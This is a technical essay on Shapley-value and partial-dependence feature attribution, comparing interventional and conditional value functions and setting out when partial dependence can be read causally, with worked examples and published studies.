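These examples seem to contradict the mathematics that made Shapley values attractive. A feature is a dummy in a model if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. The dummy axiom, which Janzing and colleagues call sensitivity, requires that a dummy receive a share of zero. The Shapley value is provably the only rule that satisfies this axiom and three others: the shares add up to the total, players with equal contributions get equal shares, and the shares are linear in the game.

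The theorem concerns the game v, not the model f, so there is no contradiction. Player i is a dummy in the game if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S. In the example with two equal features, conditioning makes v rise or fall by 1/2 when x2 joins the empty set, so x2 is not a dummy in the game, even though the model does not use it. The Shapley formula therefore correctly gives x2 a nonzero share.

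If f ignores x_i, then under PD, fixing x_i or letting it vary changes no prediction, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S and the Shapley value is zero. The model must therefore use any feature with a nonzero PD Shapley value. It may still use a feature whose Shapley value is zero, since in a linear model any feature at its mean also gets zero.

Symmetry raises a similar problem, and this one affects PD too. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x1 + x2 with independent features that are either 1 or 2, where x1 is 2 with probability p and x2 is 2 with probability q. The function is symmetric in the two features, yet at (2,2) their attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible because the Shapley value explains a deviation from the average, and a feature farther from its own mean contributes more to that deviation. They add that the symmetry axiom still holds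 for v.

This is a fair reply, but advocates of conditioning can likewise note that the dummy axiom still holds for their v. Shapley's theorem does not determine which properties of f the attributions should inherit. The case against crediting an unused input has to come from the causal premises, which imply that an input with no effect on the output played no part in producing it.

Some researchers want unused features to receive credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", in which one side asks whether a model relies on a feature through proxies. In redlining, for example, a lender refuses loans based on neighbourhood, which is a proxy for race. If race is an unused column in the data, conditioning may give it a nonzero value and so alert an auditor. PD correctly gives it zero, because the formula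 doesn't use it, but that could falsely reassure someone worried about proxies.

### Tests on linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two value functions numerically. They used linear models, for which

f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σ b_j (x_j − E[X_j])

and took b_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the true contribution of feature j. The error of a method is the difference between its Shapley value and this benchmark.

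In each simulation run, they drew the features from a multivariate normal distribution and chose new correlations, new coefficients and a new case to explain. With three features, they set one coefficient to zero and did 1,000 runs of 1,000 cases each. With ten features, they set three coefficients to zero. They computed the PD values with the SHAP software and the conditional values with the R package shapr.

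They then used a public dataset of 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random case. Here they did not know the true distribution, so they estimated the conditional averages by giving more weight to rows similar to the case.

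PD came closer to the benchmark in these tests, and its most precise results in the simulations were for the features with zero coefficients, because changing such a feature never alters a prediction and its PD value is therefore zero in any sample. For the other features, the benchmark b_j(x_j − E[X_j]) is itself the PD Shapley value of a linear model, so PD can differ from it only through estimation error. Lundberg and Lee had derived the same formula in 2017 by assuming independent features. When features are correlated, the conditional value generally differs from the benchmark even with unlimited data.

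The experiments therefore cannot show that PD is the right choice. The equation for f(x) − E[f(X)] holds whether or not the features are dependent, but reading each term as its own feature's contribution assumes that x1 should get no credit for the information it carries about x2. If the benchmark had been the exact conditional Shapley value, PD would have had the systematic error. The experiments do show that the choice matters for ordinary correlated measurements as well as for constructed examples, although some of the disagreement in the smartphone data may also come from rough estimates of the conditional averages.

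### How SHAP's value function changed

The idea of intervening on inputs is older than SHAP. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) imagines a moving company that uses software to screen job applicants. Two of the inputs, gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, are correlated. The software approves 20 per cent of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, and the number approved does not change. Replacing lifting ability in the same way raises the women's hiring by 20 per cent. The analyst concludes that the software uses lifting ability and not gender. This could matter in court, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

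Their measure of influence is the change in some quantity of interest when one input takes random values drawn independently of the other inputs. When that quantity is a single applicant's prediction, the change equals v(all features) − v(all except i) with the PD value function, which is what feature i contributes when it is added last. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work contained "all the ideas of this work at least implicitly".

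Datta and colleagues also look for proxies by intervening. They randomise one input at a time and measure how the difference between two groups' approval rates changes. If the moving company's software uses only lifting ability, randomising that input removes the difference between men and women, while randomising gender leaves it unchanged. The auditor learns which input produces the disparity without attributing an effect on the software to gender.

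Lundberg and Lee cited this method when they introduced SHAP, but used it only to approximate the conditional averages in their definition. Those averages preserve correlations between features, whereas Datta and colleagues had chosen the method because it breaks them. Other researchers naturally tried to improve the approximation. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) kept the conditional definition, on the ground that a conditional expectation summarises the whole distribution of the prediction given the known features, and developed estimates that allow for dependence between features.

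Later in 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi gave the two versions separate names and documented the failures of conditioning. Janzing and colleagues then made the causal argument in a 2020 conference paper, partly to stop people from trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately. By the time they wrote, SHAP's explainer for tree models had already switched to the PD version. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) that SHAP's creators later recommended the PD version for its causal interpretation.

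Researchers in 2026 still disagree about which version is standard. Whitehouse and colleagues write that PD has become dominant in recent work and in the most widely used software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version "standard" and sets the alternative aside. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, works with the conditional version but says the choice "is not a settled matter", which fits the evidence better than either of the other claims.

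Software defaults are also less uniform than talk of a dominant version suggests. For tree models, SHAP's documentation describes a default setting called "auto", added in version 0.47. It uses the PD version if the user supplies a background dataset to average over. Otherwise, it weights the tree's branches much as Friedman's shortcut does. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) had already noted that supplying a dataset triggered the PD version by default. In the Python package shapiq, the branch-weighting method is the default and the PD version is optional. Two analysts who explain the same tree with default settings can therefore get different values.

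The SHAP documentation adds that its interventional setting handles dependence between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. This setting averages over the background rows, as PD does, and the result is causal only with respect to the model's inputs. The software does not work out which features cause which, although users could easily take the documentation to mean that it does.

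### Examining the premises

The premise that an explanation concerns the model's output defines what is being explained, so it cannot be refuted. But people who use the argument sometimes forget this premise. Whitehouse and colleagues apply the PD value function both to fitted models and to the unknown true average of the outcome given the features, and they cite the interpretation of PD as an intervention to support this. An analyst can enter any value into a fitted model, but setting a feature for the true average outcome would mean changing actual patients or customers. The derivation above does not cover such changes.

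The distinction between inputs and real-world features matters in practice because an input sometimes changes while the feature it records stays the same, as when a clerk enters the wrong income and the bank refuses the loan. Datta and colleagues list detecting such errors as one purpose of explaining decisions. An applicant whose file contains a mistake needs to know what the model would have predicted with that entry corrected and the others unchanged.

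Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that explanations should use interventions, but they choose not to separate inputs from real-world features. Setting a feature then also changes whatever it causes in the world, so v(S) equals PD only if the features in S have no effect on the others. They make this choice because people tend to explain events by root causes. PD gives no credit to a root cause such as a genetic marker that acts entirely through other features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) compares the two causal graphs and notes that only the approach of Heskes and colleagues requires knowing how the real-world features affect one another.

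Both positions are coherent because they concern different changes. Correcting an entry on a form changes nothing else about the applicant, while a real rise in income may also change their savings and debts. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is true for a change in the applicant's actual income, but the equations Xj = Wj and output = f(X) are enough for a change in the entry.

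Richman and Wüthrich object that causal arguments often need assumptions that are hard to verify, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. This is a serious problem for claims about the world, but it is a weak objection to the premise that the inputs alone cause the output. An unmeasured confounder would have to affect the output other than through the inputs, which is impossible when the output is a fixed function f of those inputs. This does not answer their other objection, that f may have no meaningful value at combinations of inputs missing from the data.

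The equations can still misdescribe the software. Suppose a health model takes height, weight and body mass index, and the program calculates the index from the other two entries. Changing the height entry then changes the index, so one input causes another. PD computed on the three columns would change the height but keep the old index, which the program would never do. The remedy is to treat only height and weight as inputs and count the calculation of the index as part of f. The analyst should therefore decide which quantities count as the model's inputs before computing PD.

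The argument depends more on its premise about dropping a feature than the causal language suggests, because intervening on the inputs in S does not determine what to do with the others. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend replacing them with the values of one fixed comparison case x', so that v(S) = f(x_S, x'_C). Like PD, this method sets inputs from outside and gives zero to unused features. For the case (1,1) in the original ten-row example, with (0,0) as the comparison, x1 receives 10 and x2 receives 20, whereas PD gives them 5 and 10. The PD values are the average of such comparisons when each row serves in turn as x'. The causal argument rules out conditioning, but arriving at PD also requires deciding to explain the difference from the average case rather than from a particular one.

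Two of the three original authors later changed this premise themselves. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still hold that intervening is the correct way to fix features, but they no longer let the remaining inputs take all their usual values. They use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

where Z is a region in which the model's behaviour matters, typically the region that contains the data. The intervention comes first, and the average then leaves out any row that falls outside Z.

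The restriction causes a problem in the example with two equal features. If Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1), setting x2 to 1 leaves (1,1) as the only permitted row. The average output is then 1, so x2 again receives 1/4 although the model ignores it. In this extreme case, keeping to combinations that occur produces the same result that Janzing and colleagues objected to in conditioning. An explanation that avoids impossible rows therefore cannot always assign zero to every unused input.

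### Does conditioning treat correlation as causation?

Rozenfeld makes a stronger charge than Janzing and colleagues, that conditioning "assumes causation based on correlation" and so breaks a basic rule of statistics. Rozenfeld starts with two features, x1 and x2, and their two possible causal orders. If x1 comes first, it receives v({x1}) − v(∅) and x2 receives the remaining change in v. If x2 comes first, the roles are reversed. When v is defined by conditioning, the average of these two attributions is the conditional Shapley value.

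Rozenfeld interprets this average as mixing two causal stories, x1 causing x2 and x2 causing x1, even when a common cause produces the correlation and neither story is true.

The arithmetic is correct, but it holds for any game with two players, because a Shapley value is by definition an average over the orders in which players can join. Matching each order to a causal story does not show that the person computing the average believes either story. Rozenfeld's diagrams also have an arrow between the two features, because they combine an intervention on one with a conditional distribution for the other. Someone who only conditions on observed values has no reason to draw that arrow.

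The argument is also less general than Rozenfeld suggests. According to the argument, when there are more features, conditioning creates causal links in both directions between each pair of correlated features. In the coin example no pair is correlated, but conditioning still gives the unused feature x1 the largest share. That share comes from a dependence among all three features, which pairwise links cannot represent.

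A conditional expectation makes no causal claim. A forecaster can treat a falling barometer as evidence of a storm while knowing that barometers do not cause storms. Gnasso defends conditioning in this non-causal sense, as a way to identify which features carry information about the prediction. The values in the coin example make sense on that reading, because knowing x1 alone is enough to know the output with certainty, while knowing only x2 or only x3 gives no information about it. Chen and colleagues likewise say that the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on whether the user wants to describe the model or the data.

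Rozenfeld would reply that "explainability is about causality", since the user wants to know how the model produced its prediction. The criticism is right for users who do want that. Heskes and colleagues, who reject PD, agree that conditioning goes wrong when a common cause links two features, because intervening on one would not change the other. Software and papers also encourage the causal reading when they call Shapley values "contributions". In the example with two equal features, the 1/4 is correct as an average of how much x2 reveals about the output before and after x1 is known, but it is a mistake to read it as the amount that x2 added to the output.

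## When partial dependence estimates a causal effect in the world

The causal argument for PD concerns a model's output. A city considering stricter limits on air pollution wants to know how they would affect actual house prices, but lowering the pollution value in a model's input only shows how the prediction changes. PD can still answer the city's question under certain conditions. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is identical to one Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data.

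Let μ(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the true average outcome among cases with features x. Nobody knows μ in practice, and the fitted model f is an approximation to it. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, written for averages, is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ μ(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C

The right-hand side is the PD of μ. So if f equals μ and X_C is a suitable set of variables to adjust for, the PD curve gives the average outcome we would get if we set X_S to x_S for every case in the population.

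Epidemiologists do the same calculation and call it g-computation. They fit one model to treated and untreated patients, predict every patient's outcome with the treatment set to 1 and again with it set to 0, and subtract the second prediction from the first. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) describes this procedure under a newer name, the S-learner. The average difference over all patients is PD(1) − PD(0).

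### What the formula assumes

Y(x_S) is the outcome a case would have if someone set its X_S to x_S. We want the average of Y(x_S) over all cases, but we observe Y(x_S) only for cases that had the value x_S without intervention. Three steps connect this average to the observed outcomes.

1. Split the population by X_C. The overall average of Y(x_S) is the average within each group, weighted by p(x_C). This step needs no assumption.
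2. Within each group, keep only the cases that actually had X_S = x_S. Their average of Y(x_S) equals the whole group's if, among cases with the same X_C, the value of X_S tells us nothing about Y(x_S). This assumption is called ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding.
3. For the cases that remain, replace Y(x_S) with the observed outcome Y. This assumes consistency: a case that already has the value x_S has the same outcome as it would if someone had set that value.

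Within each group, μ(x_S, x_C) remains, and averaging it with weights p(x_C) gives the formula. The formula also needs overlap, meaning that x_S can occur together with every value of X_C found in the population, because μ is undefined for combinations that cannot occur.

*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) lists the same conditions and adds that ignorability holds automatically for a model's own output. For an outcome such as house prices, ignorability is a substantive assumption.

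### The back-door criterion

Ignorability concerns outcomes that nobody observed, so it is hard to judge directly. Pearl's back-door criterion replaces it with a question about the causal graph. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path from X_S to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X_S. The set X_C satisfies the criterion if

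1. no member of X_C is a descendant of X_S, that is, a direct or indirect effect of it, and
2. X_C blocks every back-door path between X_S and Y.

A path is blocked if and only if either X_C contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, such as a common cause, or the path runs through a collider and X_C contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants.

In the ten-row example, suppose that 10x1 + 20x2 is also the true average outcome, and that x2 influences both x1 and Y. The only back-door path is x1 ← x2 → Y, and adjusting for x2 blocks it. Setting x1 to 1 instead of 0 would raise the average outcome by 10, as PD indicates. The conditional curve rises by 22, and the other 12 points come from confounding. If x1 influenced x2 instead, x2 would be a descendant of x1, and PD would miss the part of x1's total effect that passes through x2.

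Zhao and Hastie illustrate the criterion with two graphs. The first contains the paths

X1 → X2 → Y

X1 ← X3 ← X4 → Y

Only the second of these is a back-door path. Adjusting for either X3 or X4 blocks it, so measuring one of them is enough. The adjustment set must exclude X2 because X1 causes it.

PD averages over all the remaining inputs, so for a model trained on X1 to X4, it adjusts for X2 whether or not the analyst wants this. To estimate the total effect of X1, the analyst has to train a model without X2. Choosing features for a causal question therefore differs from choosing them for prediction, where X2 would probably help.

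The second graph contains

X1 ← X4 → Y

X1 ← X3 → X4 ← X5 → Y

X1 → X2 ← Y

The first two are back-door paths. X4 is a common cause on the first, so adjusting for it closes that path. But X4 is a collider on the second, so adjusting for it alone opens a path that would otherwise be blocked.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let X3 and X5 be independent standard normal variables, and let

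X4 = X3 + X5

X1 = X3 + X4 + noise with variance 1/2

Y = X4 + X5

X1 has no effect on Y, but a linear model trained on X1 alone gives it a slope of about 0.73 because X4 raises both X1 and Y. Although X4 is a genuine confounder, adding only X4 to the model replaces this spurious positive slope with a spurious negative one of −0.5. This happens because, among cases with the same X4, a high X1 tends to mean a high X3, which means a low X5 and hence a low Y. The slope is 0 when the model includes X4 and either X3 or X5.

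### Housing, cars and news articles

Zhao and Hastie applied these ideas to three public datasets. They state that the causal assumptions rest only on their own judgement.

The first dataset covers 506 areas of Boston and was assembled in the 1970s to estimate what people would pay for clean air. The outcome is the median house price, and the feature of interest is the concentration of nitric oxides. Zhao and Hastie assume that this pollution causes none of the other features, which include crime, the number of rooms, distance to the city centre and the make-up of the population. They also assume that these features block every back-door path. They fitted a random forest, boosted trees and a Bayesian ensemble of trees. The PD curves suggest that pollution hardly affects the price until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the price drops. The original study had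 assumed a smooth relationship.

The drop occurs in nearly all the individual (ICE) curves of the random forest, so pollution's effect in the model is roughly additive. But every ICE curve comes from the same model, so if pollution is a proxy for something unmeasured, it is a proxy in all of them. Zhao and Hastie therefore leave open whether the drop is causal. Their first assumption is also debatable. Dirty air may drive richer households away, which would make one of the features, the percentage of lower-class residents, a descendant of pollution.

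The total effect and the PD curve differ for distance to the city's employment centres. Zhao and Hastie take the unadjusted scatter plot as the total effect, because nothing else in the data is likely to determine where an area lies. Prices rise with distance in that plot, but the PD curve falls, mainly at distances below 2 on the dataset's scale. The two do not contradict each other, because PD compares areas that are alike in crime and many other features that location affects, which violates the first part of the criterion. The PD curve suggests that people pay more to live near work if everything else is equal.

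Zhao and Hastie study the effect of acceleration on miles per gallon in 398 car models from 1970 to 1982. Acceleration, recorded as a time in seconds, depends on weight, horsepower and the other features and causes none of them, so they treat all the others as possible confounders. Acceleration and fuel economy are strongly correlated, but the PD curves are much flatter than that correlation suggests, and their direction differs among the three algorithms. Consistency is doubtful here too. An engineer who wants to change a car's acceleration without touching its weight or engine might alter the gearing or the tyres, and these could affect fuel use differently, in which case acceleration would not have a single effect.

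The third dataset contains 39,797 articles from the website Mashable, with 58 features and the number of shares on social networks as the outcome. Editors usually settle the keywords and title late, so Zhao and Hastie assume that these do not influence the other features. Articles with more keywords get more shares, but in the PD curve the effect is much smaller and occurs only below four keywords. Articles with emotionally charged titles get up to 30 per cent more shares before adjustment and at most 10 per cent more in the PD curve. The order of events makes the first part of the criterion plausible. The second part is harder to defend, because a dramatic story can lead to both a dramatic title and many shares, and the 58 features may capture drama poorly.

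In the pollution, car and news examples, PD is best read as the association that remains after adjusting for the measured features. Whether it is also the causal effect depends on what the dataset leaves out. Zhao and Hastie recommend treating such curves as hypotheses for a better-designed study and warn against using them in place of a randomised experiment.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

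Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading requires a good predictive model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable plot. A good model does not make up for missing causal knowledge, because the PD curve can be far from the causal effect even when f equals μ exactly.

Suppose that in the ten-row example x2 influences both x1 and the outcome, but nobody recorded x2. Given enough data, a model trained on x1 alone predicts the correct group averages, 4 and 26. Its PD rises by 22, because there are no other features to average over, but the true effect is still 10. More data or a better algorithm would not remove this difference, because the model's predictions are already correct.

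In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give a larger example, a simulation of 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. A customer's need for the product affects almost everything, but the data do not include it. Salespeople give larger discounts to customers who need the product less, while those who need it more use it more and report more bugs. A boosted-tree model therefore predicts fewer renewals for customers with larger discounts and more renewals for those who report bugs. In the simulation, however, discounts slightly increase renewals, reporting a bug has no effect on renewals, and encountering one reduces them.

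Dillon and colleagues used SHAP values to summarise the model, but a PD curve would have the same problem, because the misleading relationship is in the training data. They note that the model is good for forecasting revenue. It fails when a manager uses it to decide on discounts, because a new discount policy would break the link between discounts and need.

A hidden confounder can also make real causes look irrelevant. *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025) reports a simulation with many features in which an ordinary random forest spread the effect of the true causes over features that were merely associated with the outcome. The forest's PD curves for all four true causes were almost flat.

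In general, no test on the data can rule out unobserved confounding. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026), a guide for health researchers, calls its absence "unverifiable in observational data" and relies on experts in the field to identify likely confounders. The guide advises against a causal interpretation if a plausible missing confounder could reverse the conclusion.

Features that the outcome causes create a different problem. Dassen, in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, trained one model to predict ice-cream consumption from temperature and another to predict temperature from ice-cream consumption. Both PD curves rise, although eating ice cream doesn't warm the air. Such features also distort the curves of real causes. Suppose that

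Y = X + noise

L = Y + noise

where X and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The best prediction from X alone is X, and it explains half the variance of Y. Adding L changes the best prediction to X/2 + L/2, which explains three quarters. But the PD slope of X falls from 1, its true effect, to 0.5, while L receives a slope of 0.5 although changing L would do nothing to Y. Prediction has improved and both causal readings have become wrong. L is a descendant of Y and therefore of X, so it breaks the first part of the back-door criterion.

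Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, made the same point with data from a real experiment, in which a retailer randomly chose customers to receive a marketing e-mail and recorded whether they visited its website. They added a column that was the outcome plus noise. A boosted-tree classifier then scored 0.998 at distinguishing visitors from non-visitors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and SHAP ranked the added column first.

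FADO is a neural network trained on simulated causal systems to estimate the effect of intervening on each feature. It too gave the added column a large effect, as did an established method for estimating treatment effects. Someone who knew how the column was made would have removed it, which suggests that people using methods designed for causal questions still need this kind of knowledge.

Flaxman and colleagues also compared SHAP values with the true effects of interventions in 500 simulated systems for each of eight settings. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The mismatch arises partly because features in these systems cause one another. They state that Shapley values based on PD match the effects of interventions only if every feature is a root of the causal graph, with no arrows into it. This condition is stricter than the one for a single PD curve because every feature is included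 in X_S at some point, so no feature may be a descendant of another. A dataset can therefore support a causal interpretation of one PD curve but not of the Shapley values.

### What a fitted model adds in error

Even with a valid adjustment set, the analyst has f rather than μ. The total error at a given x_S is the sum of three differences:

estimated PD − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = (estimated PD − PD of f) + (PD of f − PD of μ) + (PD of μ − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)])

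The first difference arises because a finite number of rows approximates the distribution of X_C, and the second because f differs from μ. The third arises because the causal conditions fail, and collecting more data does not change it.

Dassen's simulations show the effects of the first two when the third is zero. In one simulation, a measured feature Z influences both X and Y, and so satisfies the back-door criterion. Dassen fitted random forests to between 100 and 10,000 cases and compared their PD curves with the results of setting X in the simulation. The PD curves matched those results fairly well in the middle of the range but were too flat at the ends, where data were sparse.

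*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) treats the PD of μ as a target that the PD of f estimates. It proves that if a learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its predictions average out to μ over many training sets, its PD curves average out to the PD of μ. The proof only swaps the order of two averages. However, most successful algorithms don't meet this condition, because they allow some bias in return for more stable predictions.

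Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, is a common source of bias. Suppose that Y = x2 exactly, that x2 also influences x1, and that both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the mean squared error. With a multiple of 0.1, it gives x2 a coefficient of 0.81 and x1, which has no effect on Y, a coefficient of 0.14. The model is still accurate, with an error of about 1.4 per cent of the variance of Y. But the coefficient of x1 now includes part of the effect of the confounder, x2, even though x2 is in the model.

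*Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) calls this bias "regularization-induced confounding" and finds it especially troublesome when the confounding is strong and the effect is modest. It proposes predicting the treatment from the other features and adding that prediction to the model as a feature.

In another case, Dillon and colleagues simulated a company that spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded. Advertising had no effect on renewals, and the data included both usage and upgrades, so μ does not depend on advertising once these are known. The boosted trees still gave advertising a positive effect, because it summarised several causes in one feature and so allowed a simpler model. Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewals from the confounders and then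 relates the two sets of residuals. It correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) divides the error relative to the partial dependence of μ into four parts.

| Part | Source | Behaviour for PD |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | f differs from μ on average over training sets | Equals the bias of f averaged over X_C |
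| Estimation bias | The rows used for averaging also trained the model | Zero on held-out data, negligible in their simulations otherwise |
| Model variance | A new training set would give a different f | At most the variance of f averaged over X_C |
| Estimation variance | The average uses only n rows | The variance of the ICE curves at x_S, divided by n |

The mean squared error is the square of the two biases added together, plus the two variances.

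In one simulation, μ = x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, where x1 and x2 have mean 0 and correlation 0.9. The true PD of x1 is a straight line with slope 1. Heiß and colleagues tuned two models on 1,250 cases and computed PD on held-out rows. The mean squared error of the x1 curve was 0.009 for a model built from smooth curves and pairwise interactions, and 0.30 for boosted trees. Bias made up about 96 per cent of the boosted trees' error. With 10,000 cases, their error was still 0.18, probably because PD averages over many combinations of x1 and x2 that hardly occur at such a high correlation, so the trees had little data there to learn from.

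In these simulations, computing PD on training or held-out rows made little difference for well-tuned models. For overfitted models, cross-validation helped. It splits the data into fifths, trains a model on each combination of four-fifths, computes that model's PD curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves. For overfitted boosted trees, this reduced the variance of the x2 curve to 0.13, from 0.23 when PD was computed on the training rows.

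The division also explains why some error bands are too narrow. A common band around a PD curve reflects only the estimation variance, which comes from the spread of the ICE curves for one fitted model. For overfitted boosted trees in another simulation by Heiß and colleagues, the estimation variance was 0.003 out of a total variance of 0.086. The rest came from how much the fitted model varies with the training data.

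Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the model about 15 times on resampled data and basing the band on the differences between the curves. The resampled datasets share many rows, so the curves differ less than curves from independent datasets would. In their simulations, 95 per cent bands that ignored this overlap contained the expected curve only 33 to 59 per cent of the time. A simple correction raised this to between 80 and 98 per cent. The expected curve is the average over refits, not the PD of μ, so even a correct band does not account for model bias. It also does not widen when a confounder is missing, because every refit uses the same incomplete set of features.

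Missing values add further uncertainty. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) deleted up to 40 per cent of the values in simulated data and filled the gaps by several methods. The PD curves showed very little bias, but filling each gap once and treating the guess as a real measurement made the intervals too narrow. Filling each gap many times with different plausible values and combining the results brought the PD intervals much closer to their intended coverage.

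## When one feature causes another

PD changes a single input, but an analyst may want to know what the model would predict if the real-world feature changed and the other features it influences changed in response. The resulting change in the prediction is the feature's total effect on the model's output. Its direct effect is the change in the prediction when the features it influences keep their original values.

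People in different situations need to know different effects, even when the formula is the same. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* gives two examples of a model that has two dependent binary features but uses only one. In a court, the formula predicts reoffending from earlier offences, and the unused feature is race. A convict who suspects racial bias needs the direct effect of race, which is zero. In a hospital, the same formula predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate, and the unused feature is obesity. A patient would want to know the total effect of obesity, because losing weight could slow the heart and so lower the predicted risk. The paper uses conditional averages to measure this kind of influence, because causal knowledge about features is often unavailable. But a conditional average also includes any association between obesity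 and heart rate that losing weight would not change.

### One table, three causal graphs

In the ten-row example, f = 10x1 + 20x2, so raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 10 directly. Anything more has to come through x2:

total effect = 10 + 20 × [ P(x2 = 1 | do(x1 = 1)) − P(x2 = 1 | do(x1 = 0)) ]

The do-operator here sets the real-world feature, and the value of the bracket depends on the causal graph.

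| Causal graph | P(x2 = 1) after do(x1 = 1) | P(x2 = 1) after do(x1 = 0) | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2, no common cause | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22 | 10 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

The conditional curve rises by 22 and PD by 10 under every graph, because both are computed from the same ten rows. The conditional curve gives the total effect only under the first graph. PD gives the direct effect under all three graphs, and the total effect under the last two.

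Sometimes neither curve gives the total effect. Suppose x1 influences x2 and a hidden cause also affects both. If we set x1 to 1 everywhere, nothing changes in the five rows that already have x1 = 1, four of which have x2 = 1. We cannot tell from the data what x2 would become in the other five, so the share of rows with x2 = 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. If we set x1 to 0 everywhere, the share could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, by the same reasoning. The total effect could therefore lie anywhere between 6 and 26.

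Neither formula describes a change in the world unless the analyst specifies a causal graph. Interpreting PD as an intervention on the model's inputs also requires a graph, but the analyst can usually check that one by looking at the software.

The first row of the table illustrates a general condition under which the conditional curve is causal. Let X_C(x_S) be the values that the remaining features would take if someone set X_S to x_S. If X_S is independent of X_C(x_S) for every x_S, then

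M(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C(x_S)) | X_S = x_S] = E[f(x_S, X_C(x_S))] = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The first step holds because cases that already have the value x_S also have the remaining features that go with it. The second uses the independence condition, which is met if no remaining feature causes X_S or shares a common cause with it, as with the time of year or a treatment assigned by a coin toss. For features like these, the conditional curve shows the total effect on the output and PD shows the direct effect, so plotting both separates the two effects.

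### Causal dependence plots

For other features, the analyst has to supply the causal structure. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, do this with an explanatory causal model. It consists of a causal graph of the features, an equation for each feature, and the fitted model f as the equation for the prediction. The actual outcome can be left out. To plot the total dependence of the prediction on X_S, the analyst takes four steps:

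1. For each row, work out the noise terms that make the equations match the observed values.
2. Set X_S to a value on the axis and recompute every feature downstream of it with the same noise.
3. Run f on the new row.
4. Repeat for the other values on the axis and average the resulting lines over the rows.

Keeping the noise preserves what was unusual about each case. For example, if a school has more money than expected from its pupils' family incomes, it still has more than expected after those incomes change.

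To plot the direct dependence instead, the analyst resets the downstream features to their observed values after the second step. The row then differs from the original only in X_S, so its line is the ICE curve and the average of these lines is the PD. Loftus and colleagues prove as a theorem that PD with its ICE curves is identical to the plot of "natural direct dependence". The theorem holds for any graph because the reset undoes all changes to the downstream features. They add that the theorem concerns the model's output and not necessarily the outcome.

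PD differs slightly from Pearl's natural direct effect, which keeps the downstream features at the values they would have had with X_S at its starting value. PD keeps them at their observed values. Suppose x1 causes x2 in the ten-row population and the model is f = 10x1 + 20x2 + 10x1x2. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 with x2 fixed adds 10 if x2 = 0 and 20 if x2 = 1. Half of all rows have x2 = 1, so PD rises by 15. If x1 were set to 0 in every row, only a fifth would have x2 = 1, so Pearl's effect is 12. Zhao therefore links Pearl's effect to accumulated local effects and not to PD. The two definitions agree when X_S does not interact with the features downstream of it.

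Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Loftus and colleagues simulate parental income P, school funding F and graduates' average starting salary S:

P is uniform between 0 and 1.5

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Both noise terms are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. With funding fixed, the salary changes with −P², so it falls by 2.25 as P goes from 0 to 1.5. If funding responds to P, the average salary follows 2P³ − P², which dips slightly until P = 1/3 and then climbs to 4.5 at P = 1.5. A model that learned the salary equation perfectly would have a falling PD curve and a total dependence curve that mostly rises. Nothing in this system causes P, so the conditional curve for P would equal the total dependence curve.

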